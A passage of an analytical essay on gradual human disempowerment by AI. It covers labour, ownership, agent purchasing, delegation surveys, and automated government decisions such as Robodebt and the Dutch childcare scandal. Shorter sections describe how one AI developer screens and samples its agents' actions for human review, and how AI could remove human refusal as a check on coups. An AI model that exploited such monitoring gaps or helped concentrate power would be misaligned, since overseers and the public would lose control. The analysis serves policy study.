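The five premises describe pressures that mostly act in one direction, but Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that societies also resist. He criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a related scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He argues that both scenarios describe feedback that makes the problem worse but omit feedback that would slow it down, and that they extend current trends as if people would not organise as their influence disappeared.

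Jedlička argues that people's reaction to AI will depend on how they interpret it, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank. Those who lose work or autonomy may organise, while those whose living depends on AI may form a bloc to defend it. As examples of resistance, he cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811–12, and the 2023 strike in which American screenwriters demanded rules on AI. The psychological effects could also go either way, because some users will become attached to AI companions and others will resent a system that tells them what to do. He expects the United States, China and the European Union to diverge because their institutions differ, which counts against a "global and permanent" loss.

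He calls the possible result a "social singularity", a point at which the mere expectation of transformative AI sets off reactions strong enough to redirect its development. Predicting disempowerment could then help prevent it by alarming people in time.

The missing feedback is a real gap, and Jedlička's historical cases suggest that passive acceptance is unlikely. They are less informative about whether resistance would succeed. He acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power, and that disempowerment could proceed gradually for a long time before any open resistance. He offers a wider range of possible futures but doesn't estimate how likely each one is. Kulveit and colleagues do say that people can still intervene.

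The screenwriters' strike also shows how the two accounts fit together. It hurt the studios because they needed scripts they could not yet get from AI. If resistance works partly because the people resisting are needed, it will work better before AI can do their work than after. The divergence between countries may also be temporary, if those that restrict AI fall so far behind the others that they give up their restrictions.

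### Decline, permanence and extinction

Resistance can stop a decline only if it does not weaken too quickly as people lose influence. Suppose people's influence is scored out of 100, AI adoption removes two points a year, and resistance wins back 4% of what remains. At 60 points, people would win back 2.4 a year and recover. At 40, they would win back only 1.6 and keep losing influence. The numbers are invented, but the tipping point, here at 50, follows from the assumption that people resist less effectively as they lose influence. If they instead fought harder as they lost more, there might be no tipping point.

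*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) presents a more elaborate model with a timeline. In its simulation, governments attend to visible crises, neglect slower problems and lose the staff who could have challenged AI decisions. Human capacity falls below the point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 if officials adopt measures such as better ways to contest decisions. But the model assumes that such a point exists, and Sahoo does not test the model on any historical institutions, so these figures are no basis for a forecast.

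Evidence of a decline therefore doesn't show that the decline is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about their measure of human agency, which describes the situation at the time of assessment. Showing that a loss is permanent also requires an argument that there is no realistic way to reverse it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that a gradual process leaves time to understand the problem and respond, with AI's help. That is reassuring only if people notice the loss while they can still act on it, and when the loss is relative, rising incomes may hide it.

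Drago and Laine worry about a static society in which those who owned capital when AI replaced labour stay on top permanently. In a discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, one reader objected that a stable order is implausible because an AI able to do every job could also create military, chemical or biological threats. Such threats make a permanent hierarchy less likely, but they are dangerous in themselves.

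Extinction would also require that people lose enough land, energy or food to die out, and that no human or AI with power cares enough to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues say only that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes". *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* is more pessimistic and says humans would be unlikely to survive for long. Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, estimates a 50% chance that humanity will gradually give up control in a way that leads to its extinction. His estimate and the forum notes' factor of ten are personal judgements, and data on wages, oil states or past protests cannot yet show which is closer to the truth.

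## Taking part in the economy: worker, owner, buyer, decision-maker

A purchasing clerk at the tool manufacturer loses her job, and with it her bargaining power as a worker, when the AI agent starts comparing quotations. She still has an income as an owner, because her pension fund holds shares in the firm and in hundreds of others, and their value has risen. As a buyer, she pays for her groceries with some of that money, but a shopping agent on her phone chooses them. She never had much say over what the firm made, and she won't gain any through her pension fund or her shopping.

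People influence an economy in different ways as workers, owners, buyers and decision-makers. Workers can withhold their labour. Owners receive income and usually voting rights. Buyers choose what to pay for, and decision-makers commit a firm's money and staff. Researchers have at least one indicator for each role, but none measures influence directly.

### Workers

The most common indicator for workers is the labour share of national income. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8% for non-farm businesses in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its series began in 1947. This figure is below the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues give, partly because statisticians differ over which sectors to include and how to divide self-employed people's income between labour and capital.

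The labour share began falling in about 2000, long before chatbots, and economists also blame trade, earlier automation and the market power of large firms. The measure includes the chief executive's salary in the same way as the clerk's. If the tool manufacturer dismissed ten clerks and paid one software engineer their combined wages, its labour share would not change, although ten people would have lost their bargaining power.

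Employment in the jobs most exposed to AI is a more specific indicator. In 2025, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in these jobs had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed jobs. Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh and his co-authors think rising interest rates and cuts at technology companies that had overhired during the pandemic are more likely causes than AI. Their study, described in *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026), found that hiring for exposed entry-level jobs began to weaken in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Nearly half of the 16% decline had happened by June 2023. This timing is a good argument against blaming AI for the early part of the decline, but it doesn't settle what caused the later part.

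Firms' own accounts suggest that AI more often prevents hiring than causes dismissals. In November 2026, Anthropic published interviews with 58 of its business customers. Only two had cut jobs because of AI, but about two-thirds had hired fewer people and ten had hired more, according to HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*. The sample doesn't represent the whole economy. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's own hiring has also shifted, with junior staff falling from 27% to 9% of its technical hires, even though the company tripled in size in a year and its total technical hiring grew. People whom firms never hire don't appear in counts of dismissals, and they have no workplace in which to bargain.

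Employment figures also don't measure how much power people have in their jobs. One of the 58 customers had hoped AI would let it hire 90% fewer claims processors than planned. But Inc. Russia reports that the customer's staff kept taking more than ten minutes to check some claims that were supposed to take two. At another firm, staff resistance made managers withdraw an AI agent they had already introduced. Both groups got their way because their firms still needed them. Five other firms dismissed employees who refused to use AI.

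Anthropic's economists count the slow checking as an obstacle to adoption. A regulator deciding whether people were meaningfully involved in those claims might disagree, because a proper review may take ten minutes. The interviews don't show which view is right, because nobody planted errors to test what the extra eight minutes caught.

### If machines could do all the work

Economists have modelled what would happen to pay if AI could do everything people do. Kulveit and colleagues drew on simulations by Korinek and Suh, whose *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) assumes that all work consists of small tasks of varying complexity. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level keeps rising. The tasks are complements, so doing much more of one is of little use without more of the others.

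In this model, automation lowers wages by crowding people into the remaining tasks. Investment in machines raises wages by making what machines produce plentiful, which makes human work more valuable. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages can rise forever. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines can eventually do all of them and wages collapse. Wages can also fall before then if automation advances faster than investment.

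Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work. It separates bottleneck work, which growth requires, from supplementary work, which the economy can grow without. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. A person's wage approaches the cost of the computing power that could replace her, and labour's share of income approaches zero.

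Wages can stay steady even when labour's share of income is tiny. As a simplified example, suppose a country has 100 million workers, and renting enough computing power to do one worker's job costs $50,000 a year. No employer will pay a person more than that, and competition between employers keeps pay from falling below it.

| Computing power, in workers' worth | Yearly wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
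| 100 million | $50,000 | 50% |
| 900 million | $50,000 | 10% |
| 9.9 billion | $50,000 | 1% |

People's pay is the same in every row, but it becomes a smaller part of a much larger total. If the rent on computing power fell to $5,000, wages would fall with it. The labour share is therefore a good measure of workers' relative position, but not of whether they are poor.

These results depend heavily on their assumptions. Both models assume competitive markets, and Restrepo gets a result of zero by letting computing power grow without limit. The assumption that computers can do all valuable work would fail if customers insisted on a human midwife or priest.

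### Owners

Income that no longer goes to workers goes to owners. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest 1% of American households own about half of all household-held shares and mutual funds, while the poorer half own about 1%. In the Fed's 2022 survey, 58% of families owned at least some shares, mostly through retirement accounts, so the clerk's small stake in company profits is typical. Ordinary savers can also miss much of an AI company's growth if it happens before the company lists its shares.

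Ownership figures measure who is entitled to a company's profits, which can be very different from who directs it. The clerk's fund manager votes her shares and will probably never ask what she thinks. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta with less than a fifth of its shares, because his shares carry extra votes. A country could spread share ownership evenly across its population and still leave a dozen people in control of its largest firms. An index of owners' influence would have to count votes as well as shares, and record who casts them.

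### Buyers

Households with income can still influence firms through what they buy, as long as they make the choices themselves rather than leaving them to AI agents. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports an IBM finding that 41% of consumers use AI assistants to research products and 31% use them to find deals. Neither figure counts purchases made by an agent. Payment records are not much better, because they don't distinguish orders an agent chose from orders it only submitted.

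To study how AI agents choose products, Amine Allouah and colleagues built a mock online shop and had AI models buy things from it in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025). They randomly varied each product's position, price, ratings and labels to see how these affected the models' choices. All the models favoured the top row of the page, but their preferred columns differed. The models tended to avoid products marked as sponsored and to prefer those the shop endorsed. Like people, they preferred lower prices and better ratings, but some models did so much more strongly than others. Small changes to a product's description, written to appeal to AI buyers, could substantially increase its sales.

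*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft study, found a cruder bias in a simulated market where customers' agents dealt with sellers' agents. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave sellers 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. Both experiments used 2025 models, and newer ones may make better choices.

If most customers used such agents, sellers would compete on whatever the agents respond to, such as a place in the top row or a reply within a second. The clerk would still pay for everything, but her tastes would have less effect on what firms produce. If ten million households used the same model, its bias toward one column of a page would push their purchases toward the same products. The clerk can check her influence by telling the agent that she will pay 10% more for free-range eggs and seeing whether her orders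 change.

An agent can also make a buyer more powerful. Few people have time to compare two hundred electricity tariffs or find out which brands belong to a company they are boycotting. An agent can do both at every purchase, so a boycott that once needed constant attention might need only one instruction. Whether the clerk gains or loses as a buyer depends on whether she gives the agent such instructions and how faithfully it follows them.

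### Decision-makers

Surveys of how many decisions firms have delegated to AI give wildly different answers, mostly because they ask different questions:

- The Wharton School asked managers how they use AI. Some 48% let it do work but require a person's approval first, 35% use it for drafts and suggestions, and 17% let it run on its own with monitoring or spot checks, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?* (2026).
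- Deloitte found that 40% of organisations let AI decide or act without approval to some or a moderate extent, as IO+ reports in *AI is reshaping work, but businesses are slow to adapt* (2026).
- Tata Consultancy Services, which sells AI services, found that 10% let agents decide without human agreement in several business functions at once, according to Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*.
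- The research firm 3Gem found that 62% of 200 British business leaders use AI for most of their decisions, according to Dir.bg's *Ръководители все по-често прехвърлят вземането на решения на AI*. "Use" could mean asking for a second opinion.

A survey by a company that sells CV templates found that 59% of managers used AI in layoff decisions and that 43% of those had let it finalise one without review, which is about a quarter of all the managers. IBTimes UK's *AI Now Decides Who Gets Fired at Major US Firms* (2026) wrongly gives the share of all managers as 43%. A quarter would still be a lot of people, and California's new law on AI-only firing targets this practice, but managers who had done it only once would also be counted, so the survey doesn't show that it is routine.

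None of these surveys weights decisions by importance. If a firm's AI answers a million customer emails while its directors decide which factories to close, the firm could seem to have delegated nearly all its decisions to AI.

Anthropic has published a more precise measure for one kind of work, its own AI research. Its R&D Automation Index rates tasks on a scale developed by the research institute Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. *AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026) reports that the share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

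The company is measuring itself, using ratings made by its own models, and it is not a typical firm. Even if the 26% is accurate, "leads" describes how much of a task the AI carries out. The person who writes the general instruction may still have made the most important decision about the task, so the index is a better measure of how much work people delegate than of how much influence they lose.

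Anthropic reports that about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and that they made more than a billion decisions that month. Software screened every action before the agents took it and blocked about one in 47,000. The monitoring system also flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people received about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. This could be adequate if the software reliably picks out the worst cases, but people would then depend on it to choose what they see, much as the head of personnel depends on the agent that screens his applicants.

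METR reviewed Anthropic's development from August to October 2026 and estimated that it was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR found that researchers still used the models mainly as assistants, and that Anthropic had removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents at Anthropic spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. The company still needs its researchers for now, but this waiting gives it a reason to let the agents continue without asking.

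Outside AI companies, the best evidence is *Humans in the Loop*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study published in April 2026 (not the law review article of the same title mentioned earlier). The researchers interviewed executives, managers and employees at more than 20 companies in health, retail, finance and manufacturing between 2023 and 2025. Where firms introduced generative AI, workers moved from doing a task to supervising it. Some customer service staff stopped talking to customers and began overseeing a bot's conversations. In October, EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) discussed the study alongside Kulveit and colleagues' much broader claims.

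Supervising automated systems can be a promotion or a demotion. The MIT researchers compare nuclear plant operators, whose jobs are well paid and interesting, with people who mind automated factory equipment, who often earn less. They found that companies used the same technology in very different ways, and concluded that managers have more choice than they tend to admit. They found no consistent effects on the skills jobs require, and their summary does not include the share of decisions delegated to AI.

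The start-up Andon Labs has gone much further, putting Claude in charge of a small store in San Francisco, including its staff. In July 2026, according to Inc. Russia, Claude dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had first given him only a formal warning, and decided to dismiss him after someone at Andon Labs asked whether he was right for the job. Claude formally made the decision, but the question may have determined it. To find out, the company would have to rerun the case without the question, which is far easier with software than with a human manager.

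Firms have also not settled who is responsible for such decisions. When the Wharton researchers asked more than 1,000 business leaders who should be responsible for a serious AI error, about a quarter chose the employee using the tool, a quarter that employee's manager and a quarter the risk department. About 10% chose the supplier, and about 10% didn't know.

### The Human Agency Scale

Most of these measures start from what AI does. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, start from how much a task involves a person. Their Human Agency Scale has five levels:

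- H1: the AI agent does the task entirely on its own.
- H2: it needs a little human input to do the task as well as possible.
- H3: the agent and the person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the agent needs human input to complete the task.
- H5: the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

A higher level isn't necessarily better. The clerk might be glad to see the formatting of invoices fall to H1.

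Between January and May 2025, the researchers surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that people do on a computer. Each worker recorded a short spoken interview about their job, then rated only tasks they knew. After considering whether they enjoyed a task and whether they feared for their jobs, workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted AI to do it for them completely. They then rated how much collaboration the task would need, which gave its level on the scale. Separately, 52 people who develop or research AI agents rated what was feasible with the technology of the time.

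On average, workers rated their desire for AI to take over above the midpoint for 46.1% of tasks, most commonly because they hoped to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, the figure was only 17.1%. But workers wanted to stay more involved than the experts thought necessary in 47.5% of tasks. The two groups chose the same level of involvement for 26.9%, and workers chose a lower level for the remaining quarter or so.

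The survey question only partly supports the usual interpretation that workers want more agency than the technology requires. Workers were asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A clerk who answers "considerable" may want to keep doing part of the work, or may think that AI is bad at her job. Among the workers who voiced concerns in the interviews, 45% mentioned distrust of AI's accuracy or reliability, compared with 16% who mentioned its lack of human qualities. If distrust explains most of the gap between workers' answers and what the technology requires, that gap could shrink as the systems improve, even if workers' wishes stay the same.

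The experts also agreed with one another only moderately (0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Their ratings are out of date because today's agents can do more than those of early 2025, so experts would probably put many tasks at a lower level now.

The scale is also limited as a measure of influence, because its upper levels describe an AI that needs people, and an AI can need people who have no control over it. Someone who spends all day typing in characters that an AI system can't read is at H5 but has no say over what the system does with them. The director who wrote the system's targets may hardly be involved in the task. A high rating shows that workers have something to bargain with, but they still need a way to use it.

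### Giving workers a voice

Some proposals would give workers a voice in how firms introduce AI. OpenAI's 2026 policy paper acknowledges that AI could concentrate wealth and power and that workers need a say in its deployment, according to *A Rational Optimist View Of Preventing Agency Decay*, by a commentator writing as onepercentrule. This is a notable acknowledgement from a leading AI company. But a say can mean anything from a suggestion box to a veto, and OpenAI's own interests favour the weaker forms because delays cost it sales.

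The commentator also cites a Stanford report on businesses. In that report, the largest productivity gains came when AI handled more than 80% of the work and people reviewed only exceptions. Workers who asked to review more would be asking their employer to give up some of those gains.

In German companies with more than 2,000 staff, employees elect half of the supervisory board, but the chair, who normally comes from the shareholders' side, can break a tie, so the shareholders win if each side votes as a bloc. Works councils, which employees elect at individual workplaces, have a stronger right over technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance. An employer needs the council's agreement before introducing it, and a conciliation board decides if they cannot agree. A council can therefore change the terms on which an employer introduces an AI system of this kind, which the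 employees' board members cannot do by themselves.

Such rights protect people who already have jobs, but not the junior programmer whom nobody hired, and a workplace with fewer than five permanent employees cannot elect a works council. An MIT policy brief, described in PYMNTS's *MIT Says AI Development Should Help the Workplace, Not Control It*, recommends that governments act earlier by encouraging AI that helps nurses, teachers and electricians do more expert work. If that succeeds, employers will still need many workers, whose bargaining power will not depend on a special law. But developers would have to build tools that make workers more valuable even when replacing them would be more profitable, so the subsidies or rules would have to be strong.

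### Taxes, basic income and public funds

Other proposals are meant to protect people's income if work stops paying. Taxes on AI income would mostly protect government revenue. If a government taxes wages at 30% and capital not at all, and wages fall from 60% to 10% of national income, its revenue falls from 18% of national income to 3%. A tax of about 17% on capital income would make up the difference. That rate is not high, but the tax would be hard to collect from companies that can move their profits abroad. A tax aimed only at AI would also need a rule for how much of the tool manufacturer's profit comes from its AI agents and how much from its steel.

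A basic income protects people as buyers. It can also strengthen them as workers, because people who can pay the rent can refuse a bad job, but this helps only while employers want to hire them. A generous payment that nobody could cut off would remove much of their dependence on the state, but it would not give them a vote in any company.

Broad ownership of capital comes closer to replacing what workers lose, because shares can provide both income and votes. If national income were $90,000 a head and owners received 90% of it, a public fund that owned a tenth of all capital and earned the average return could pay everyone $8,100 a year. Business Today reported that Anthropic had committed 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. Whether any such fund gives people a say depends on who votes its shares and whether they can outvote the other shareholders.

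### Income without a say

Suppose all of this goes well for the clerk. She receives a comfortable income for life from a public fund, and no official can reduce it. AI agents run the tool manufacturer and most other firms. The fund's managers also use AI, and they vote its shares as they think best. The manufacturer then decides to close its plant and flood the valley for a reservoir to cool its computers.

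She still has some power as a buyer, because she can spend her money as she likes and firms that want it will bake the bread she prefers. But she has no job, so she cannot strike, and the fund's managers do not ask her about the reservoir. A boycott of hand tools will fail if the firm that makes them now earns most of its money by renting computing power to other AI-run firms. Household spending steers what firms make for households, so if it falls from 70% of output to 20%, households will have less influence over the economy even if every one of them is richer.

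The clerk's income gives her no remedy if the managers' judgement gets worse. Even a welfarist who thinks the reservoir does more good than harm should want her to have one.

Beneficiaries of English trusts have been in a similar position for centuries. They receive income from property that trustees manage, and usually cannot tell the trustees what to buy. But they can demand accounts, sue for mismanagement and ask a court to replace the trustees. Since *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), adult beneficiaries who together own the whole interest have also been able to end the trust by agreement and take the property.

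A public fund could give its beneficiaries comparable rights. Fifty million people can't be expected to agree unanimously, so a majority would have to be able to dismiss the managers or instruct them how to vote. The beneficiaries would also need advisers independent of the managers to help them judge the accounts. Even with these rights, they might lose the vote on the reservoir if the fund held only a tenth of the shares. To stop the reservoir, they would need a larger stake or a planning authority that can refuse permission.

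## Taking part in government: discretion, appeal and political voice

A planning authority could still stop the reservoir. The official who handles the application may see a reason to refuse it, and the clerk can answer the public consultation and vote against the councillors who run the authority. If the authority approves the plan and orders her to sell her house, she can appeal. AI can weaken all of these checks even if officials still handle applications and people can still appeal and vote.

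### Officials who decide

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky studied public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, such as police officers and welfare workers. He claimed that their decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out" (quoted in Bovens and Zouridis, *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, 2002). Legislators can't foresee every case, so someone has to decide whether an insurance payment counts as income, or whether a speeding driver needs a fine or a warning.

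Bovens and Zouridis describe how this discretion disappeared from Dutch student grants. Officials once knew many of the students, phoned to ask how they were doing, and estimated the income of parents who kept poor accounts. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. By the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposals, and in practice they pressed a button to accept. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the students' forms and the computer decided. A person assessed an application only if the student objected.

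Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. It becomes a system-level bureaucracy when applicants enter their own data and no official handles ordinary cases. Discretion then belongs to the designers and lawyers who translate the law into software, because they choose how to define its vague terms. The designers of the student grant system interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that a court later rejected. A designer's misreading can harm everyone the rule covers, rather than only the people whose files one caseworker handles.

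The officials who used to decide student grants were not always fair, however. They gave some girls smaller grants because girls could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. The car could not have affected a decision made by software that had no record of it. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose when software supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred when it supported only part of one, because officials relied on it too heavily. Partial automation may therefore be worse than either full automation or none.

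Those systems applied fixed rules. A current language model can read a letter explaining why a payslip is missing, so automated decisions can be less rigid than they were in 2002. But designers still choose the model and its instructions. Zouridis and Bovens (2020) extend the argument to agencies that use data science to decide where to intervene.

### The power to refuse

Discretion also lets officials and soldiers refuse orders. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check, because a leader would no longer need so many people to cooperate.

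Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through 20 officials, each with a 10% chance of refusing or alerting the press, and one such act is enough to stop it. The order then succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If AI replaces all but two of the officials, the probability rises to 81%.

One person's refusal is often not enough to stop an order, though. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but other commanders carried out the order. Officials probably find it easier to refuse if they know that colleagues share their doubts. Banks warns that AI systems may discourage professionals from asking one another for advice, which would give them fewer chances to learn of shared doubts.

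Officials who are free to refuse abusive orders can also refuse lawful ones. In 2015 a county clerk in Kentucky stopped issuing marriage licences because she objected to same-sex marriage, which the US Supreme Court had just legalised, and for the couples she turned away, her discretion was the abuse of power. Such cases are a good reason to limit discretion over licences and student grants, where the criteria are clear and a wrongful refusal can do lasting harm. They are a weaker reason to limit soldiers' discretion over orders to fire on a crowd, because soldiers who wrongly refuse can usually be overruled later, but a massacre can't be undone.

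An AI system might also refuse illegal orders. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers design AI agents to do so, particularly agents that work for governments. Unlike a human official, such an agent would have no pension to lose by refusing. But whoever controls its training could remove this behavior from every copy at once, whereas a government has to replace disobedient soldiers one by one.

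To detect a decline in human control, a parliament could ask how many people must cooperate for the state to stop a family's benefit or use force, and how many of them could refuse without losing their jobs. Either number can fall even if the remaining officials override the software as often as before.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme took most officials out of the job of checking benefit recipients' income, which they had done by hand. Between 2015 and 2019 it raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains the change. The Department of Human Services had long compared the income that recipients declared with tax records. Each year it picked out about 20,000 files with the most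 suspicious discrepancies, and a compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt was supposed to review 866,857 possible overpayments, mostly without an officer.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the automated process:

1. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records.
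2. It divided that income evenly among the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the average with what she had reported for each fortnight.
4. If the average was higher, the department invited her to prove that she had not under-reported.
5. If she failed to do so, it demanded repayment.

Suppose a student earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, at $2,000 a fortnight, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. She truthfully reported no income in those 13 fortnights. The system would count $1,000 of income in each of them and calculate that she had been overpaid. It used fixed rules and no AI in the modern sense. The Royal Commission called the rules "extremely rigid", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

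Australian law required the department to use people's actual fortnightly income. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not comply. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed.

The process was designed so that recipients would rarely reach a human being. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters, and compliance officers were told to send people to the website. Recipients had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of recipients made contact, so the department could expect to average the income of most of the rest.

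Many people who objected to their debts won. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that in 431 cases the Administrative Appeals Tribunal was not satisfied that debts based on averaged income were accurate. In another 114 it accepted averaging, but without considering the relevant law. The department did not appeal the rulings it lost, and it kept averaging other recipients' income. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted never having read an important 2017 ruling. The tribunal did not routinely publish such decisions, so other recipients were unlikely to know about them.

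The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government, also failed to stop the scheme, finding in April 2017 that it was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that one senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation, and that another misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal. The Commission referred neither official to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence. Averaging ended only after the Solicitor-General advised the government in September 2019 that aspects of it were unlawful.

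*Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes public servants who raised concerns about Robodebt and felt silenced, and some who left. According to *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt* (Mulgan, 2024), without clear legal warnings from the public service, ministers could keep saying that the scheme was sound. The calculation with 20 officials is therefore too optimistic for organisations where superiors can ignore an objection.

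### The Dutch childcare benefits

In the Netherlands, officials and judges were much more involved, but thousands of families still suffered. The parliamentary inquiry report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020) described how the tax authority had wrongly treated parents claiming childcare benefit as fraudsters.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications for the risk of error, and officials examined those that scored highest. The Dutch data protection regulator later found that the authority had acted unlawfully by using whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a risk indicator in the model. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that officials who received high-risk files were not told why the files had scored high. The algorithm was only part of the scandal, because the authority also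 investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to parents who used them.

Much of the damage came from how people read the law. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her own small share of the childcare costs, the authority demanded the entire benefit back. A mother who had received €10,000 and could not account for €300 might owe the full amount. The law had no hardship clause allowing officials to make exceptions, and many believed they had no choice.

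Parents who objected often waited far longer than the legal time limit, and neither they nor the judges always got the complete file. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families, and an in-house lawyer, Sandra Palmen, advised the authority to compensate parents in the same group of cases, but it did not follow her advice. The inquiry blamed parliament and the courts as well as the authority and ministers, and the government resigned in January 2021.

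Australian recipients often persuaded a tribunal, but the department ignored its decisions. Dutch parents took their cases to human judges, who agreed with the authority. Another human reviewer applying the same rule would not have helped them much.

### What makes a decision contestable

Both countries had appeals, so a legal right to appeal is not enough to make a decision contestable. The person affected first has to know that the decision was made, that software was used to make it, and which facts and rules it was based on. The agency should have to prove the debt, because it has the staff and the records. The person also needs enough time, someone to help, and a pause in debt collection during the dispute. The reviewer must be independent and able to reject the rule as well as the result. If the person wins because the rule is wrong, the agency has to stop applying it to others.

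The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended several of these measures, including plain-language notices about automation, access for independent experts to the underlying rules, and publication of significant tribunal decisions. It also recommended a body with the power to audit automated decisions. Services Australia, the department's successor, says the government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle. Bovens and Zouridis had proposed publishing decision trees and adding hardship clauses two decades earlier.

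Governments tend to count appeals, but a low number could mean either that decisions are good or that the appeals process is hopeless. The success rate is also misleading. If an office wrongly refuses payments to 1,000 people, 50 appeal and 40 of them win, the success rate is 80%, yet only 4% of those wronged get their money. A better indicator is the share of wrongful decisions that the office corrects, which it can estimate by auditing a random sample that includes people who never complained. The office should also report how long it takes to change a rule after losing a case over it, which took years in Robodebt.

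### A human decision or a well-calibrated one

Article 22 of the GDPR is the best-known attempt to give people a right to a human decision. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, tests four justifications for such a right: accuracy, a person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and wider effects on society. He concludes that none supports the right in general. A human reviewer may add more errors than she removes, and a chance to be heard mostly helps people with the confidence and money to use it.

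In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq imagines wealthy parents appealing low grades their children deserved. Suppose 100 of them appeal and fallible teachers raise 30 of the grades. If ten students with wrongly low grades also appeal and eight succeed, the appeals have introduced 30 errors and fixed eight.

Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Courts and regulators would examine the whole tool, including its data, error rates and treatment of different groups, and require improvements for everyone. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* interprets this as a right to better decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them. Huq would keep machines out of decisions that involve ethical judgement and decisions where there is nothing suitable to predict.

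Solove and Matsumi (2024) are more sceptical of machines, arguing that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. Algorithms also tend to rely on what can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision. But Solove and Matsumi agree with Huq that humans often review algorithmic output badly, so their argument supports having people make some decisions from the start more than adding a reviewer at the end.

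Robodebt and the Dutch scandal support Huq on one important point. If auditors had compared averaged income with real payslips in a few hundred files, they would have exposed the problem before the department sent out hundreds of thousands of letters. Having a person make the decisions would have helped only if that person had rejected averaging. But testing accuracy could not establish whether averaging was legal, or whether a mother should lose €10,000 over €300. Settling those questions required someone who could listen to an argument and reject the rule.

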